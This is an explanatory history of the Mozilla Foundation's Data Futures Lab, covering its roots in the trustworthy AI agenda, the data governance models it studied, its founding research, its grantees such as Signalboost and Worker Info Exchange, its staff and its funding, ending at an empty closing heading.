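# The founding of Mozilla's Data Futures Lab and its place in the Mozilla Foundation's trustworthy AI agenda

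## What was the Data Futures Lab, and why did Mozilla make data governance part of trustworthy AI?

The Data Futures Lab was a programme of the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit that owns the maker of the Firefox browser. It funded people building alternatives to corporate control of personal data and connected them with researchers and other funders. The Foundation planned the Lab in 2020 and opened it at its own festival in March 2021, with a session announced in Mozilla Festival's *Mozilla Data Futures Lab Launch* (2021). By November 2024 the Lab no longer existed as a standalone initiative, according to Siegel Family Endowment's *Building a Human-Centric Data Economy* (2024), a case study by one of the Lab's funders.

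### Data governance and its alternatives

Data governance means the rules and processes for how data is collected, accessed, controlled, used and shared. The Lab's glossary, Mozilla's *What do we mean by the terms we use?*, emphasizes that these rules determine who gets to decide. On most consumer services, the company that collects the data makes all the decisions, relying on a consent process that Mozilla considered broken. "Alternative" data governance moves some of that power to data subjects, the people the data describes. Data stewardship is a narrower term for when an intermediary looks after data, or rights over data, for a group of beneficiaries, with their consent and for a defined purpose.

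Usage was looser than these definitions suggest. Van Geuns and Brandusescu (2020) wrote *Shifting Power Through Data Governance* with the Foundation's research team. The report used "stewardship" to mean guidance towards a societal goal and "governance" to mean a process for making decisions and exercising power, but it listed the same seven models under both words. They catalogued more than 250 publications to arrive at the list.

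| Model | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data cooperative | Members pool data in an organisation that they usually own and control democratically | Driver's Seat, where on-demand drivers pool driving data and share the profit when the cooperative sells it to city agencies |
| Data commons | A community pools data as a shared resource, under rules that vary from one commons to the next | OpenStreetMap, a shared map of the world |
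| Data collaborative | Companies and other holders make closed data available to inform research or public policy | Global Fishing Watch, which maps fishing activity from the vessel tracking data of six countries |
| Data trust | A trustee manages data rights solely in the interest of the beneficiaries | UK Biobank, a charitable company whose trustees look after genetic data from half a million people |
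| Data fiduciary | An intermediary stands between a person and the data collectors, with a duty of care like a doctor's or lawyer's | Digi.me, an app in which people store their data and choose who may have it |
| Indigenous data sovereignty | Indigenous peoples govern the collection, ownership and use of data about themselves | Traditional Knowledge Labels, which mark digitised heritage as, say, sacred or for seasonal use only |
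| Data marketplace | People sell or trade their own data | Streamr, where individuals and businesses bundle and sell real-time data |

The models overlap, and a single project can combine several. The data trust is the least established of them. Mozilla chose UK Biobank as its example in the white paper discussed below, but van Geuns and Brandusescu found so few real data trusts that they resorted to OpenCorporates, a company database that a trust oversees, and admitted that it did not neatly fit their definition.

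Much of the interest in data trusts came from a weakness in the proposal to make big platforms fiduciaries for their users. A platform would then owe loyalty to both its shareholders and its users. A trustee owes loyalty only to the beneficiaries, and could also bargain with companies or enforce data rights on behalf of the whole group. The drawback is that trust law exists only in some countries, including the UK, the US and Canada. Critics were harshest about data marketplaces, arguing that paying people for data encourages collection that should not happen at all. In its *README* to the same research, Mozilla answered "Not to us" to the question of whether all this was about selling personal data.

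### How the Foundation came to focus on AI

Mozilla's trustworthy AI agenda grew out of a strategy the Foundation adopted in 2016 to build a movement for a healthier internet through fellowships, campaigns, an annual festival and a regular report. A review in September 2018 found that strategy too broad and concluded that the work needed a specific and measurable direction, according to *Foundation/AI*, a page on Mozilla's public wiki. Staff cut a list of possible goals to four, and in November 2018 the Foundation announced that it had recommended one of them, "better machine decision making", to its board.

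Mozilla's archive of the process shows that the AI goal built on the 2018 movement-building theme, which was personal data, and that about 60% of the movement-building programme's resources would go to the new goal over the following years.

The Foundation had not yet decided what the goal would mean in practice. In a post from early 2019, Mark Surman, its executive director, weighed several versions: helping people to question or opt out of automated decisions, acting as a watchdog over companies, pressing for open software and training data, concentrating on a region such as Europe, or defending rights in general. He explained that the Foundation would organise people rather than build AI because Mozilla's own work on the technology was "modest at this point" and it would have to gain influence through allies.

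By March 2019 the goal had become "trustworthy AI", a phrase Mozilla took from the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI. Mozilla defined it as AI that is demonstrably worthy of trust, is designed with privacy, transparency and human well-being in mind, and comes with accountability for any harm it causes. The old name still appears in Mozilla's *Foundation/AITheoryofChange*, a project plan with a timeline starting in April 2019.

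Also in April, the Foundation narrowed its scope to consumer technology: general-purpose products for a wide audience, such as social platforms, search engines, ride-hailing apps and smart speakers. In the preface to its white paper, Mozilla later acknowledged that government surveillance, police facial recognition and automated weapons fell outside its usual focus. It defended the choice by arguing that new technologies often become normal in consumer products before governments adopt them, so work on consumer technology could influence how governments use it.

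The board settled the long-term aim in July 2019. The Foundation announced it the next month in Mozilla's *Update digging deeper on trustworthy AI*. As an example of a shorter-term outcome it might pursue, the Foundation suggested getting governments to mandate data trusts, as a way to drive the development of trustworthy products. It did not yet have a detailed plan, but six months later it was planning to fund data trusts itself.

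Mozilla set out the whole scheme in a white paper, releasing a draft with its *Request for comment* in May 2020. Mozilla's *Trustworthy AI White Paper* (2020) dates the final version, *Creating Trustworthy AI*, to 15 December. On its release, Mozilla called it "more like an action plan" than a traditional piece of research, and said that the $20 million or more it spent each year on movement building was now focused on trustworthy AI. This figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier 60%, which would make the amount about $12 million. In either case, data governance was one item within a much larger budget.

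### Where data trusts enter the theory of change

The white paper centres on a theory of change, a map of the steps by which an organisation expects its work to lead to its long-term goal. Mozilla's *Introduction to the Theory of Change* gives the goal as "In a world of AI, consumer technology enriches the lives of human beings." Two principles, agency and accountability, support this goal. Agency is proactive and means that designers build personal control, privacy and transparency into AI from the start. Accountability is defensive and means that companies face consequences when their systems discriminate, abuse data or put people in danger.

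In its *Executive Summary*, Mozilla then named four areas that would have to change: industry norms, the technology and products on offer, consumer demand, and regulation. Each area has four short-term outcomes. Data trusts and data commons belong to the first outcome for technology and products, which calls for new technologies and data governance models "to serve as building blocks for more trustworthy AI".

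A building block, in this sense, is a component that is ready for developers to use. Mozilla's *Building New Tech and Products*, the chapter on this area, includes governance models alongside technical components such as federated learning and differential privacy. Federated learning, a method from Google researchers, trains a model across many people's devices without collecting their data in one place. Differential privacy anonymises data statistically so that nobody can pick out an individual from a trained model.

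The chapter groups legal arrangements for data with software libraries because of what each arrangement would do for someone making a product. A data trust would hold its members' data and negotiate with companies over its use. Each trust would set its own terms, and people could choose the one whose terms suited them. A cooperative would bargain in a similar way and share the benefits among its members. A commons would offer datasets that anyone can use, since few companies have access to training data. Mozilla already ran a commons called Common Voice, a collection of recorded speech with more than 250,000 contributors, 4,200 hours of audio and 40 languages.

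Mozilla named data governance as its first step in the second area, with an initiative to connect and fund people building working prototypes, although its August 2019 example had pointed to regulation. One reason was that the GDPR, the European data protection law, works through the rights of individuals, and the white paper called for "bottom-up" legal structures that would add collective control. Miguel Morachimo, a programme officer at Mozilla, told Siegel Family Endowment years later, "There was a vacuum for collective rights." People could set up a cooperative or a trust without waiting for a new statute, and a foundation could give them a grant to do it.

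### The argument, and how much of it Mozilla could support

Mozilla explained most fully why data deserved this place in a planning draft of 2 February 2020, *MoFo 2020 OKRs* (2020). (OKRs are objectives and key results, yearly goals paired with measurable targets.) Machine learning systems learn from data, so what anyone can build depends on the data they can reach. The biggest pools belong to the tech platforms and other companies behind everyday digital life. Control of those pools therefore determines what is possible with AI and, in the draft's words, "who can innovate, who makes money, what decisions get made". Mozilla argued in the conclusion to the white paper that if stewards held large pools for the benefit of the public or the people who created the data, power would shift, and users and small developers would be on a much more level footing with the big companies.

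The claim about concentration was the easiest to accept, and Mozilla mostly assumed that readers already agreed with it. It observed that most smaller companies relied on datasets or ready-trained models from firms such as Google and IBM. But the white paper's list of problems also includes the vast computing power and human labour that AI consumes, and a cooperative with an excellent dataset would still have to find both. Data was one source of the platforms' advantage, but Mozilla's argument does not show that it was the decisive one.

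Mozilla's researchers compiled a database of more than 110 initiatives as evidence that alternative approaches to data governance existed. They found that data commons were especially well established, but that the ideas had little acceptance outside a handful of European countries, Canada and the United States.

Mozilla acknowledged that it was assuming such projects could shift power on any scale. Van Geuns and Brandusescu answered "No" when asked whether existing initiatives in farming, health or mobility were a credible challenge to the surveillance economy, and they reported few examples that could scale. "We don't know whether alternative data governance is the answer," they wrote, but they concluded that it deserved a try. Mozilla was more hopeful in the white paper, where it said it believed new governance models could be as transformative over the next quarter century as open source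 software had been over the last, "if" they worked at scale. It cited the history of the web, where regulators, open source developers and consumers had together broken Microsoft's hold on browsers. That history shows that a dominant company can lose its hold on a market, but it isn't evidence that a data trust would weaken one.

The last step in the argument, from control over data to better AI, got the least attention, and two of Mozilla's examples weaken it. With federated learning, the data never leaves people's phones, but the company running the training still decides what the model is for. A data commons that anyone can use is also open to the largest platforms, which are the best equipped to exploit it.

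The February 2020 draft already included a "data trust lab" and a fund for pilot projects, while Mozilla scheduled its landscape analysis of data stewardship for May to November of that year. In its case study, Siegel Family Endowment traces the Lab partly to a landscape analysis in which Mozilla found innovators held back by a lack of money for experiments. Staff may well have heard the same complaint in the 2019 expert interviews, but the published research could only shape a programme that the Foundation had already tentatively planned.

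### The 2020 objective, and Mozilla as a possible steward

The Foundation turned the argument into one of its organisation-wide objectives for 2020: to increase the number of data stewardship innovations that could accelerate the growth of trustworthy AI. Mozilla's final list attaches three key results to it:

- $3 million raised for bold, multi-year initiatives on data stewardship, as an indicator of growing philanthropic support;
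- 10 awards or fellowships for prototypes or other concrete exploration;
- 4 "concentric 'networks of practice'" engaging with the Data Futures Lab.

The third target had changed since February, when it was a 50% rise in interest among developers and investors, measured by survey. The survey would have tested whether anybody wanted the building blocks. The new target counted groups taking part in Mozilla's own programme, which was easier to achieve but revealed less about demand. All three final targets measured activity (money, awards and participation). The project's name also changed, from "data trust lab" to "Data x Lab" in a wiki edit that spring and then to Data Futures Lab, which made trusts one model among several rather than the subject of the project.

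In the early drafts, Mozilla planned to begin by surveying the field and connecting and funding the people working in it, but it might later go into "the business of being a data steward itself", so that ordinary people could deal as a group with the platforms and other users of their data. This went well beyond running Common Voice, where volunteers donate recordings for anyone to use. Mozilla would have represented people in dealings with companies over data those companies already held, much as a trustee or a union would. The quoted phrase was in the February draft and stayed on the wiki until Mozilla cut the page down to a list of targets in the spring. The final list contains no explanations, so the omission does not prove that Mozilla had changed its mind.

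In a 2025 interview for Axios' *How Mozilla is adapting to the AI age*, Mozilla described a new social enterprise as "essentially a Wikipedia for ethical training data", where communities would own and share their datasets. This is closer to a commons than to the bargaining agent in the 2020 draft.

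## How was the Lab set up, and what was it meant to do?

The Foundation built the Lab in stages between spring 2020 and spring 2021, and announced its launch twice. By the second announcement, it had published research and chosen the first grantees.

### From working name to official launch

When Mozilla edited its draft objectives on 29 March 2020, the project was still called the "Data x Lab", with the x apparently a placeholder. The research meant to guide it began in the week of 11 May, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Foundation/Weekly Priorities/2020-05-11* (2020), one of the weekly notes that staff posted on the public wiki. By 29 June, the notes used the name Data Futures Lab. The Foundation's fellows were due to hold a round table on the "Data Futures (Proto)Lab" on 20 July, according to that week's notes, and by 10 August the fellowships and awards team was discussing grants.

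Mozilla announced the Lab publicly in September. A forum post, *Mozilla Data Futures Lab*, reproduces the announcement's headline: "Mozilla's new Data Futures Lab launches with research on data governance alternatives". In the subheading, Mozilla promised to connect and fund people building prototypes with collective models of data governance. At that point the Lab consisted of a name, a plan and some studies. It announced its first grantees in December, according to Mozilla's *Next steps on trustworthy AI*, a post from early 2021.

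The second launch was at MozFest, Mozilla's yearly festival, which ran from 8 to 19 March 2021. The festival billed the session as the Lab's "official launch". The panel included J. Bob Alotta, the Foundation's vice-president for global programmes, and Martin Tisné, managing director of Luminate, a philanthropic organisation that backed the Lab.

This is why sources disagree about when the Lab began. Siegel Family Endowment dates its work to 2021–2024, while Mozilla Foundation's *Four organizations rethinking our data economy*, a later post welcoming new grantees, puts the launch in 2020. The Foundation's plan for 2021, *Foundation/2021/OKRs*, explains both dates. It describes a "proto" Lab at the start of the year and schedules the full launch and the hiring of staff for the following months. The Lab began in 2020 if counted from its first grants, but March 2021 is the better date for the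 Lab as a staffed programme.

### Four aims and three targets

The 2021 plan placed the Lab's work under an objective to "accelerate more equitable data governance alternatives to advance trustworthy AI". The objective's three key results set targets for four kinds of work.

The Lab's most concrete task was paying for prototypes. Its Prototype Fund would support yearly cohorts of projects, each testing a data governance model in a working product or service. Staff would document what succeeded and what failed, and use the results to write criteria that other builders could follow. The Foundation wanted seven projects tested with real users during 2021. Not all seven had to be grantees, because the plan also listed the Foundation's supporter database and Common Voice, a speech collection it was about to take over. The requirement to test with users made this target more demanding than the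 2020 count of awards. But the Foundation had not yet defined success, and planned to work out the criteria during the tests.

A second fund, the Infrastructure Fund, was for resources that many builders could share. Mozilla Foundation's *How should the Data Futures Lab support builders*, a post from March 2021, gives data schemas, open privacy tools and legal templates as examples of shared infrastructure. A new cooperative that can adapt an existing contract doesn't have to pay a lawyer to write one from scratch. None of the three targets measured this work directly.

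The Lab was also meant to bring together researchers, policymakers, activists, designers, developers, lawyers and funders. The Foundation expected each new participant to add money or expertise, making the Lab more useful to those who joined later. Existing funders would recruit others, including some from outside technology. The plan set a target of six stakeholder groups "established as constituents" of the Lab but does not define "constituent".

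The last aim was to close the legal gap in collective rights and win people protection from harm done to them as a group. The Foundation planned for grantees to use existing laws on behalf of workers or consumers, while a policy working group developed proposals for collective data rights in the EU, the UK, Canada and India. It also planned recommendations for the new US administration. Together these made up the five jurisdictions in the target, but the target required only that they "utilize our input", which a regulator could do without changing any law.

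### The founding research

Mozilla published the studies behind the Lab as a series called *Data for Empowerment*. Van Geuns and Brandusescu wrote the study of seven governance models. Six were the approaches that came up most often in their catalogue of publications, and they added data marketplaces as an honourable mention. Researchers in Africa, Latin America, South East Asia, and Central and Eastern Europe then helped look for working examples.

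The plan was to sort real projects into categories from the literature, but the models overlapped too much for this to work. The ideas had a low profile outside a few rich countries, which could mean that few people elsewhere were trying such things, or that they were doing so under other names.

Mozilla Foundation's *Library*, its list of publications, dates this study 16 May 2020, but the document itself is dated September. The later date must be right, because the staff notes show that the team was still finishing the theoretical part in late July. The other two studies in the first batch are dated 16 September, so "May" is probably an error.

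One of those two, Mozilla Insights' *Failure Modes for Data Stewardship*, is a "red team" brief that Mozilla itself commissioned to find ways data stewardship could fail. Porcaro (2020) did this in *What Could Go Wrong* by inventing projects and describing how they went wrong. In the chapter on exclusion, Mozilla Foundation's *Part II*, parents of chronically ill children form a cooperative to protect their health data. It recruits by word of mouth and meets during working hours, so its members are richer and whiter than patients in general. When a company uses the data to build an algorithm that predicts severe illness, Black and Hispanic patients get worse care.

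In another of Porcaro's stories, an immigration group collects migrants' testimonies and places them with a trustee, promising to keep them closed until the migrants have died. A new government gets a warrant and arrests several of the migrants, though the trustee has done nothing wrong. A duty of loyalty protects people from exploitation by a steward, but it doesn't stop a court order. Porcaro advised that the safest course is often not to collect the data at all. This advice was awkward for a programme based on the idea that better stewards would make pooling data safe and useful.

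The fourth study, *What Helps?*, came out on 31 March 2021, in the same month as the official launch. Katya Abazajian wrote it for Mozilla, with Bex Hong Hurwitz as a lead contributor, to find out what builders of alternative data governance needed and who was already helping them. They compiled a database of 114 "supporting entities", organisations that assist builders with research, money, open technology, standards, legal advice or a community. From November 2020 to January 2021 they also interviewed more than 20 organisations, which were supporters, builders or both.

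Research and policy advice was the most common kind of support. Legal help was among the rarest, although builders wanted hands-on guidance in setting up legal structures. Interviewees felt cut off from others doing similar work, and most wanted to see more real examples. Abazajian found that a project had to get its technology, its business model and its members' way of making decisions right at the same time, and that very few had all three in place.

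The evidence about demand was thinner. Abazajian suggested starting with groups that already had ways of making decisions together, such as trade unions and credit unions, since they would need only the technology. Almost all the builders who answered a short survey thought their users would trust a collective of their peers with personal data more than they would trust themselves or their government. But the builders were describing their own users, a weakness the study acknowledges. One interviewee doubted that principles would attract anyone, saying that "talking about the philosophy of why it's better is not going to cut it."

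The study made four recommendations to the Lab:

- help builders to record and share what they learn, which they rarely have time to do;
- fund and promote Indigenous-owned and local organisations, especially outside North America and Europe;
- connect builders across regions, for instance through mentoring or meetings on a shared problem;
- write rules for a "sandbox", a setting in which builders can experiment without harming vulnerable people.

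Sixteen of the 21 organisations listed as participants were based in North America or Europe, so the second recommendation also describes a gap in the study itself. The study's more practical suggestions included a speakers' bureau, to get builders into policy meetings that big technology companies dominated, and early grants for shared infrastructure.

*What Helps?* came too late to guide the first grants. The grantees were public before the interviews had finished, and one grantee, Consumer Reports, was also an interviewee. The 2021 plan, written before the launch, already included an Infrastructure Fund. Abazajian also acknowledged that the study's purpose, to inform the Lab's strategy, had probably influenced the questions.

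### The first three projects

Van Geuns and Brandusescu had named three areas of particular interest to Mozilla: voice technology in many languages, the use of mobility data to support labour rights, and stronger privacy rights for consumers. Mozilla's Common Voice already covered the first area. Two of the Lab's first three grants went to the other two areas, and the third grant went to a messaging service for activists.

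That service, Signalboost, let an organiser send encrypted messages to thousands of people from a single phone number through the messaging app Signal, so nobody had to reveal their own number to the group. One of its founders reported in *Signalboost is now part of Mozilla's DataFutures Lab* (2021) that more than 15,000 people had created or joined channels. They had used it to organise Black Lives Matter marches, to distribute supplies during the pandemic and to run a security hotline for activists in Burma. The $100,000 grant was for expanding the service, studying its users' needs and building relationships with grassroots groups.

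Signalboost does not fit any of the seven models well. It needed to hold as little data as possible and prove that it was doing so. To deliver messages, it had to keep the phone numbers of every channel's subscribers on its servers, the sort of list that a hostile government would want. According to Mozilla Foundation's *A Data Futures Lab Update*, from June 2021, a Mozilla security engineer was helping the team work out how to encrypt the stored numbers. The team was also considering an audit by an outside body or by the users, so that people would not have to take its promises on trust.

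Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, wanted to make data rights easier to use. Californian law entitles residents to ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them, but they must normally ask each company separately. Consumer Reports proposed to act as their authorised agent and send the requests for them. By June it had built an open source tool that let people give it this permission, and was helping to write a technical standard for exchanging requests. It was also working with a design firm, Simply Secure, on stories about how a consumer data cooperative or trust might look. The Lab's project page, Mozilla Foundation's *Data Futures Lab*, describes the resulting app, Permission Slip, as a way for consumers to set permissions for what companies can do with their data.

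### From data requests to collective control

The third grantee, Worker Info Exchange, worked with ride-hailing drivers. That name appears in both Mozilla's June update and the Signalboost announcement, but another Mozilla post has "Platform Info Exchange". The founder, James Farrar, drove for Uber in London and set up a union branch for minicab drivers. In an interview with Open Society Foundations, he discussed an earlier case in which he used the EU's data protection law to try to make Uber release drivers' data.

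The project shows how people might gain power by using their individual rights together. Drivers on a ride-hailing app cannot see how the company allocates work or why it dismisses people. But each driver has the right to make a subject access request, a formal demand for the data that a company holds about them. Although one driver's file reveals little about the system, comparing files from hundreds of drivers could show whether the algorithm treats them differently.

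Worker Info Exchange therefore made requests on drivers' behalf, using a third-party service to verify their identities. According to Mozilla Foundation, a court in Amsterdam confirmed that the organisation could represent drivers and file requests for them, and ordered Uber and Ola, an Indian competitor, to hand over important data and explain how their surveillance systems worked. In a separate case, a Dutch court ordered Uber to reinstate and compensate six drivers it had wrongly dismissed based on automated decisions.

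The work described so far enforces rights that individuals already had. Deciding how to use the data once it arrives is harder. If every driver must agree separately to each use, decisions may come too slowly for the pool to help in bargaining. If the organisation decides alone, a distant body again controls the drivers' data. Worker Info Exchange wanted drivers to keep ultimate control over data about themselves, and considered letting their trade unions help to decide on collective uses. In a worker-led data trust, trustees would control the pooled data and could use it to investigate the algorithm or negotiate over pay on the drivers' behalf. In June 2021 the organisation had only begun to discuss its governance model, and both drivers and unions needed training before they could make such decisions.

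Three months before the Lab announced the grant, Porcaro had imagined almost exactly this project in a story. British ride-hailing drivers use access requests to build a database of their wages, and the companies agree to a fairer system of pay in a deal that requires the drivers to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The companies go on discriminating in countries where drivers have no right to request their data, or too little economic power to bargain with it. The scheme works fully for its members but doesn't help anyone else, which is a serious problem for a Lab that hoped to find models others could copy. The Lab's campaign for collective rights in several jurisdictions was one possible answer, since a successful model could spread only where the law allowed it.

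### Why Mozilla started small with its own data

Mozilla had also considered doing this kind of work itself. Its early plans for 2020 mentioned becoming a data steward, and that year it asked two outside experts what this might involve: Sarah Gold of the design firm Projects by IF and Sean McDonald of the data governance firm Digital Public. Mozilla Foundation's 2021 post *Exploring better data stewardship at Mozilla* summarises their three biggest ideas.

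Mozilla could become a "data union" that represented people's data rights collectively, negotiating better terms with companies and enforcing the law when they refused. It could put the data volunteers were already donating through projects such as Common Voice into a trust or cooperative that would manage it for their benefit. Or it could offer a digital assistant, backed by a data trust, that would negotiate with technology companies in real time over how they used each person's data.

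The first idea is the closest to Worker Info Exchange's work, and by McDonald's account it would have demanded a lot. In Mozilla Foundation's *A Couch to 5K Plan for Digital Governance*, McDonald argued that managing people's rights is a different job from managing their data, and that "Unenforceable rights aren't rights." An organisation that negotiates for its members needs a way to apply pressure through regulators or the courts when talks fail. It would also have to take sides openly, which organisations tend to avoid. McDonald reported that none of the examples had become a line of business that Mozilla could start straight away.

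Mozilla Foundation found the ideas compelling but could not see how to put any of them into practice. The scenarios came "without context, leadership or products". The Foundation decided to start with its own projects, "the places where we have data and context and leaders". Projects by IF's *Unlocking 3 strategic opportunities with Mozilla* describes the same shift. After testing concepts with users and running workshops, the team concluded that the Foundation should first put its internal data in order and show itself that it could be trusted.

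The firm also credits its work with leading to the Lab and to Common Voice, but the dates make this doubtful. Mozilla Foundation's *Foundation/Weekly Priorities/2020-09-07* (2020) shows that a contract with Projects by IF on data use cases was just beginning. By then the Lab had a name and was discussing grants, and Common Voice had been collecting speech for years. The work may well have influenced the 2021 objective, which added the Foundation's own handling of data to the programme of grants.

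Mozilla had good reasons for caution. A failed data union would have let down the people who had entrusted it with their rights, and Mozilla had no team with experience of running one. Through the Lab, it could pay others to try, at about $100,000 a time in Signalboost's case, and learn from the results. But Mozilla also gave up, at least for now, the option in which its size and reputation would have mattered most, since a company can ignore a small cooperative more easily than it can ignore the maker of Firefox.

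The Mozilla Foundation's *Walking the talk when it comes to data stewardship* describes a plan to spend 2022 reviewing how the Foundation handled data in Common Voice, in a project that collected reports of bad YouTube recommendations, and in everyday work such as newsletters, donations and festival registrations. One question was whether supporters should have a collective say in how the Foundation linked those records.

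## Who worked on the Lab, and what did it cost?

The Lab had a small staff and drew much of its expertise from the rest of the Foundation. Mozilla named some of the people involved but gave no headcount. Siegel Family Endowment put the grants the Lab awarded from 2021 to 2024 at $1.5 million. That figure excludes the Lab's running costs, and it is harder to say what those were or who paid for the Lab.

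### Staff, researchers and fellows

At first the Foundation ran the Lab through people it already employed. J. Bob Alotta, the vice-president for global programmes, was the executive responsible for the data stewardship objective in both 2020 and 2021, and each target under it had its own lead. In 2020, according to Mozilla, Kasia Odrozek led the target for networks taking part in the Lab, Melissa Huerta the one for awards and fellowships, and Mark Surman the one for fundraising. In 2021 Odrozek kept the Lab's own target, which now concerned the six stakeholder groups. Mehan Jayasuriya took over the target for projects to be tested with users, and Mathias Vermeulen the one for collective data rights. Target leads did not necessarily hold posts at the Lab, so Odrozek's role is not enough to establish that Odrozek was its first director.

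The Lab got a dedicated head, Champika Fernando, in 2021. Mozilla Foundation's *Champika Fernando will lead Mozilla's Data Futures Lab* describes a career at Google, the MIT Media Lab and the Scratch Foundation, where Fernando had been interim executive director. Scratch is an open-source editor that more than 200 million young people have used. Fernando had worked as an engineer, researcher, product manager and fundraiser, which suited a programme that gave money to people with working products. Fernando did not have a background in the law of trusts or cooperatives, and the Lab relied on others for that expertise.

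Three programme officers also spoke publicly about the Lab's work. Jayasuriya, by then a senior programme officer, introduced the second group of grantees in February 2022. Lisa Gutermuth introduced the 2024 infrastructure grants, and Miguel Morachimo explained the Lab's approach in Siegel Family Endowment's case study. Only Gutermuth's published title included the Lab's name, so the other two may have divided their time between programmes.

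The Insights team, which produced the founding research, was separate from the Lab's team. Mozilla Foundation described it as a partner, and the two teams worked together on research to guide the Lab's strategy. Insights was part of Alotta's department, Global Programs, which also included the festival and the fellowships and awards team.

Mozilla Fellows were a third group. They were outside specialists whom the Foundation supported for a fixed period, and they advised the Lab's grantees directly. The Lab listed four:

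- Anouk Ruhaak (2021–2022), who designed data trusts and argued for their use;
- Sylvie Delacroix (2021), a professor working on law and the ethics of data;
- Richard Whitt (2021), the founder of GLIAnet, a project to build web services around trustworthy fiduciaries;
- Brandi Geurkink (2022), a senior fellow who had created Mozilla's campaign on YouTube recommendations.

Three of the four were experts on the legal and ethical questions that the grantees found hardest. Geurkink had led targets in the Foundation's plans for 2020 and 2021.

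The fellows mattered even more before Fernando arrived. In slides for a February 2021 board meeting, Mozilla Foundation (2021) called them the Lab's "initial brain trust" and counted eight fellowships and three grants towards its 2020 target of ten awards or fellowships. The slides are marked "Mozilla Confidential" and come from a third party's website. It is unclear how they got there, so their figures deserve more caution than those Mozilla published itself. They list a headcount of 31.5 for Global Programs and a 2021 budget of $15.2 million, including about $7 million for fellowships and awards, but do not list the Lab separately.

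### Who paid for it

The Lab listed Luminate, Siegel Family Endowment and Mozilla itself as its funders on its website. None of them stated the value of its support.

Luminate recorded in a public database that its grant was "to establish the Data Futures Lab" as a home for new stewardship models that would allow collective action and collective rights over data. The entry shows no amount. Grantable's *Mozilla Foundation*, a profile compiled from US tax filings, lists a single grant from the Luminate Foundation, of $500,000 in 2020. This is probably the founding grant because the donor and date fit, although the profile does not state the grant's purpose.

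Siegel Family Endowment's list of gifts for 2021 includes $250,000 to the Mozilla Foundation but does not specify a share for the Lab. Most or all of it probably went there, because the letter accompanying the list mentions the Lab, and no other Mozilla project, among the work of Siegel's grantees. The support continued the next year. Siegel's *Year in Review 2022* (2022) has a page on the partnership, again with no amount. Siegel may also have made an earlier gift, since the Foundation's board slides already credit it with core funding in 2020. The $250,000 could equally be a payment on a promise made that year.

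| Funder | Amount | Year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminate | Probably $500,000 | 2020 | To establish the Lab |
| Siegel Family Endowment | $250,000 | 2021 | Not specified, but probably the Lab |
| Siegel Family Endowment | No amount given | 2022 | Continued partnership with the Lab |
| Mozilla | No amount given | Not specified | General support for the Lab |
| Gates Foundation, German and French governments | Part of about $6 million | 2020 | Data stewardship projects |

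The identifiable outside money therefore comes to at most $750,000, half of what the Lab reportedly gave away. Mozilla or further gifts from Siegel must have covered much of the rest. Mozilla's contribution would have come largely from Firefox. The board slides forecast the Foundation's total income for 2020 at $26.1 million, including a $16.4 million royalty from the Mozilla Corporation for using the trademark. They attribute part of that year's increase to strong search revenue.

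### The $3 million target

The last row of the table covers the Foundation's 2020 goal of raising $3 million for data stewardship. In the February 2021 slides, the Foundation told its board that it had raised about $6 million, twice the target. This is the only figure for the amount raised.

One slide describes the whole $6 million as money raised "for Data Futures Lab". A more detailed slide divides it into core funding for the Lab, from Luminate and Siegel, and funding from the Gates Foundation and the German and French governments for projects it does not name. Some of the money may have been for Common Voice, because another slide lists $3.5 million in Common Voice funding among the milestones for Mozilla's work in Africa. If the $6 million includes that funding, about $2.5 million remains for the Lab and everything else.

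The $6 million total also looks too large to be cash received in 2020. The Foundation expected only $5 million in restricted donations (gifts that donors earmark for a purpose) that year across all its programmes. The total probably included money promised for later years.

The target covered data stewardship in general, so if the slides are right, the Foundation met it. But this does not show that the Lab had $3 million to spend, let alone $6 million.

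### The grants

The Lab's first round of grants gave $300,000 to three projects. The next four grantees, announced in February 2022, received $100,000 each, as reported in DT Next's *Mozilla adds 4 privacy-centric organisation to Data Futures Lab*. Mozilla Foundation's *2023 Data Futures Lab Cohort Call for Proposals* offered four awards of up to $100,000 from a pool of $400,000. The last round, from the Infrastructure Fund, gave five projects up to $50,000 each, according to Mozilla Foundation's *The Data Futures Lab welcomes its 2024 Infrastructure Fund awardees* (2024).

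| Round | Projects funded | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype grants | 3 | $300,000 |
| 2022 cohort | 4 | $400,000 |
| 2023 cohort | 5 | $400,000 (planned pool) |
| 2024 infrastructure grants | 5 | Up to $250,000 |
| **Total of these rounds** | **17** | **Up to $1.35 million** |
| Infrastructure grants, 2021–2023 | 3 | No amounts given |

Even if every grantee in 2024 received the maximum, these rounds fall $150,000 short of Siegel's $1.5 million. The most likely explanation is the three earlier infrastructure grants, which the Mozilla Foundation lists without amounts. They went to Consumer Reports in 2021 for a technical standard for data requests, Te Hiku Media in 2022 to document a Māori data licence, and the Data Nutrition Project in 2023 for a meeting on how to audit datasets. Adding them brings the number of grants to 20, matching the number of funded projects in Siegel's case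 study, so the $1.5 million should include both the first round and these three grants.

The Foundation's tax return explains part of the difference. Mozilla Foundation's *Form 990 (2021)* (2022), the yearly return that US charities file, lists five American grants labelled "Data Futures Lab", totalling $550,000. Four are for $100,000 each. Three of those went to Digital Democracy, Driver's Seat and PLACE, which all belong to the 2022 cohort, so the Foundation recorded that cohort's grants in its accounts the year before. The fourth recipient, the Action Research Collaborative in the Bronx, probably received the money for the Drivers Cooperative, the remaining member of the cohort, though the return does not confirm this.

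The fifth grant was $150,000 to Consumer Reports. This equals the missing amount, but the match may be a coincidence. Consumer Reports was also one of the first three grantees, and if its share of that round was $100,000 and fell in 2021, only $50,000 would be left for the technical standard. It is unclear whether the first round belongs to 2020 or 2021. The Foundation counted it among its results for 2020, but in announcing Fernando's appointment it said it had made the awards "earlier this year", meaning 2021.

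The costs of the 2023 and 2024 rounds are also uncertain. The 2023 call was for four projects, but the Lab funded five. If the Lab added money for the fifth rather than splitting the same pool five ways, that round could have cost up to $500,000. The 2024 round may have cost less than $250,000, because the Mozilla Foundation set its limits by stage of development: $10,000 for an idea, $25,000 for a project in development or testing, and $50,000 only for one already in use. Siegel's figure is presumably rounded, too. The published sums are close enough to make $1.5 million believable, but they don't confirm the exact amount.

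In slides for the board's November 2021 meeting, which come from the same third-party website, Mozilla Foundation (2021) asked the board to approve five Lab grants of $100,000. The fifth was for Digital Green, which wanted to develop a better way for small farmers in India to give informed consent to the use of their data. The Lab probably never made this grant. Elsewhere in the slides, the Foundation expected to make only four grants that month, and Digital Green is missing from every later list, including that of the 20 funded projects.

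### What the Lab cost to run

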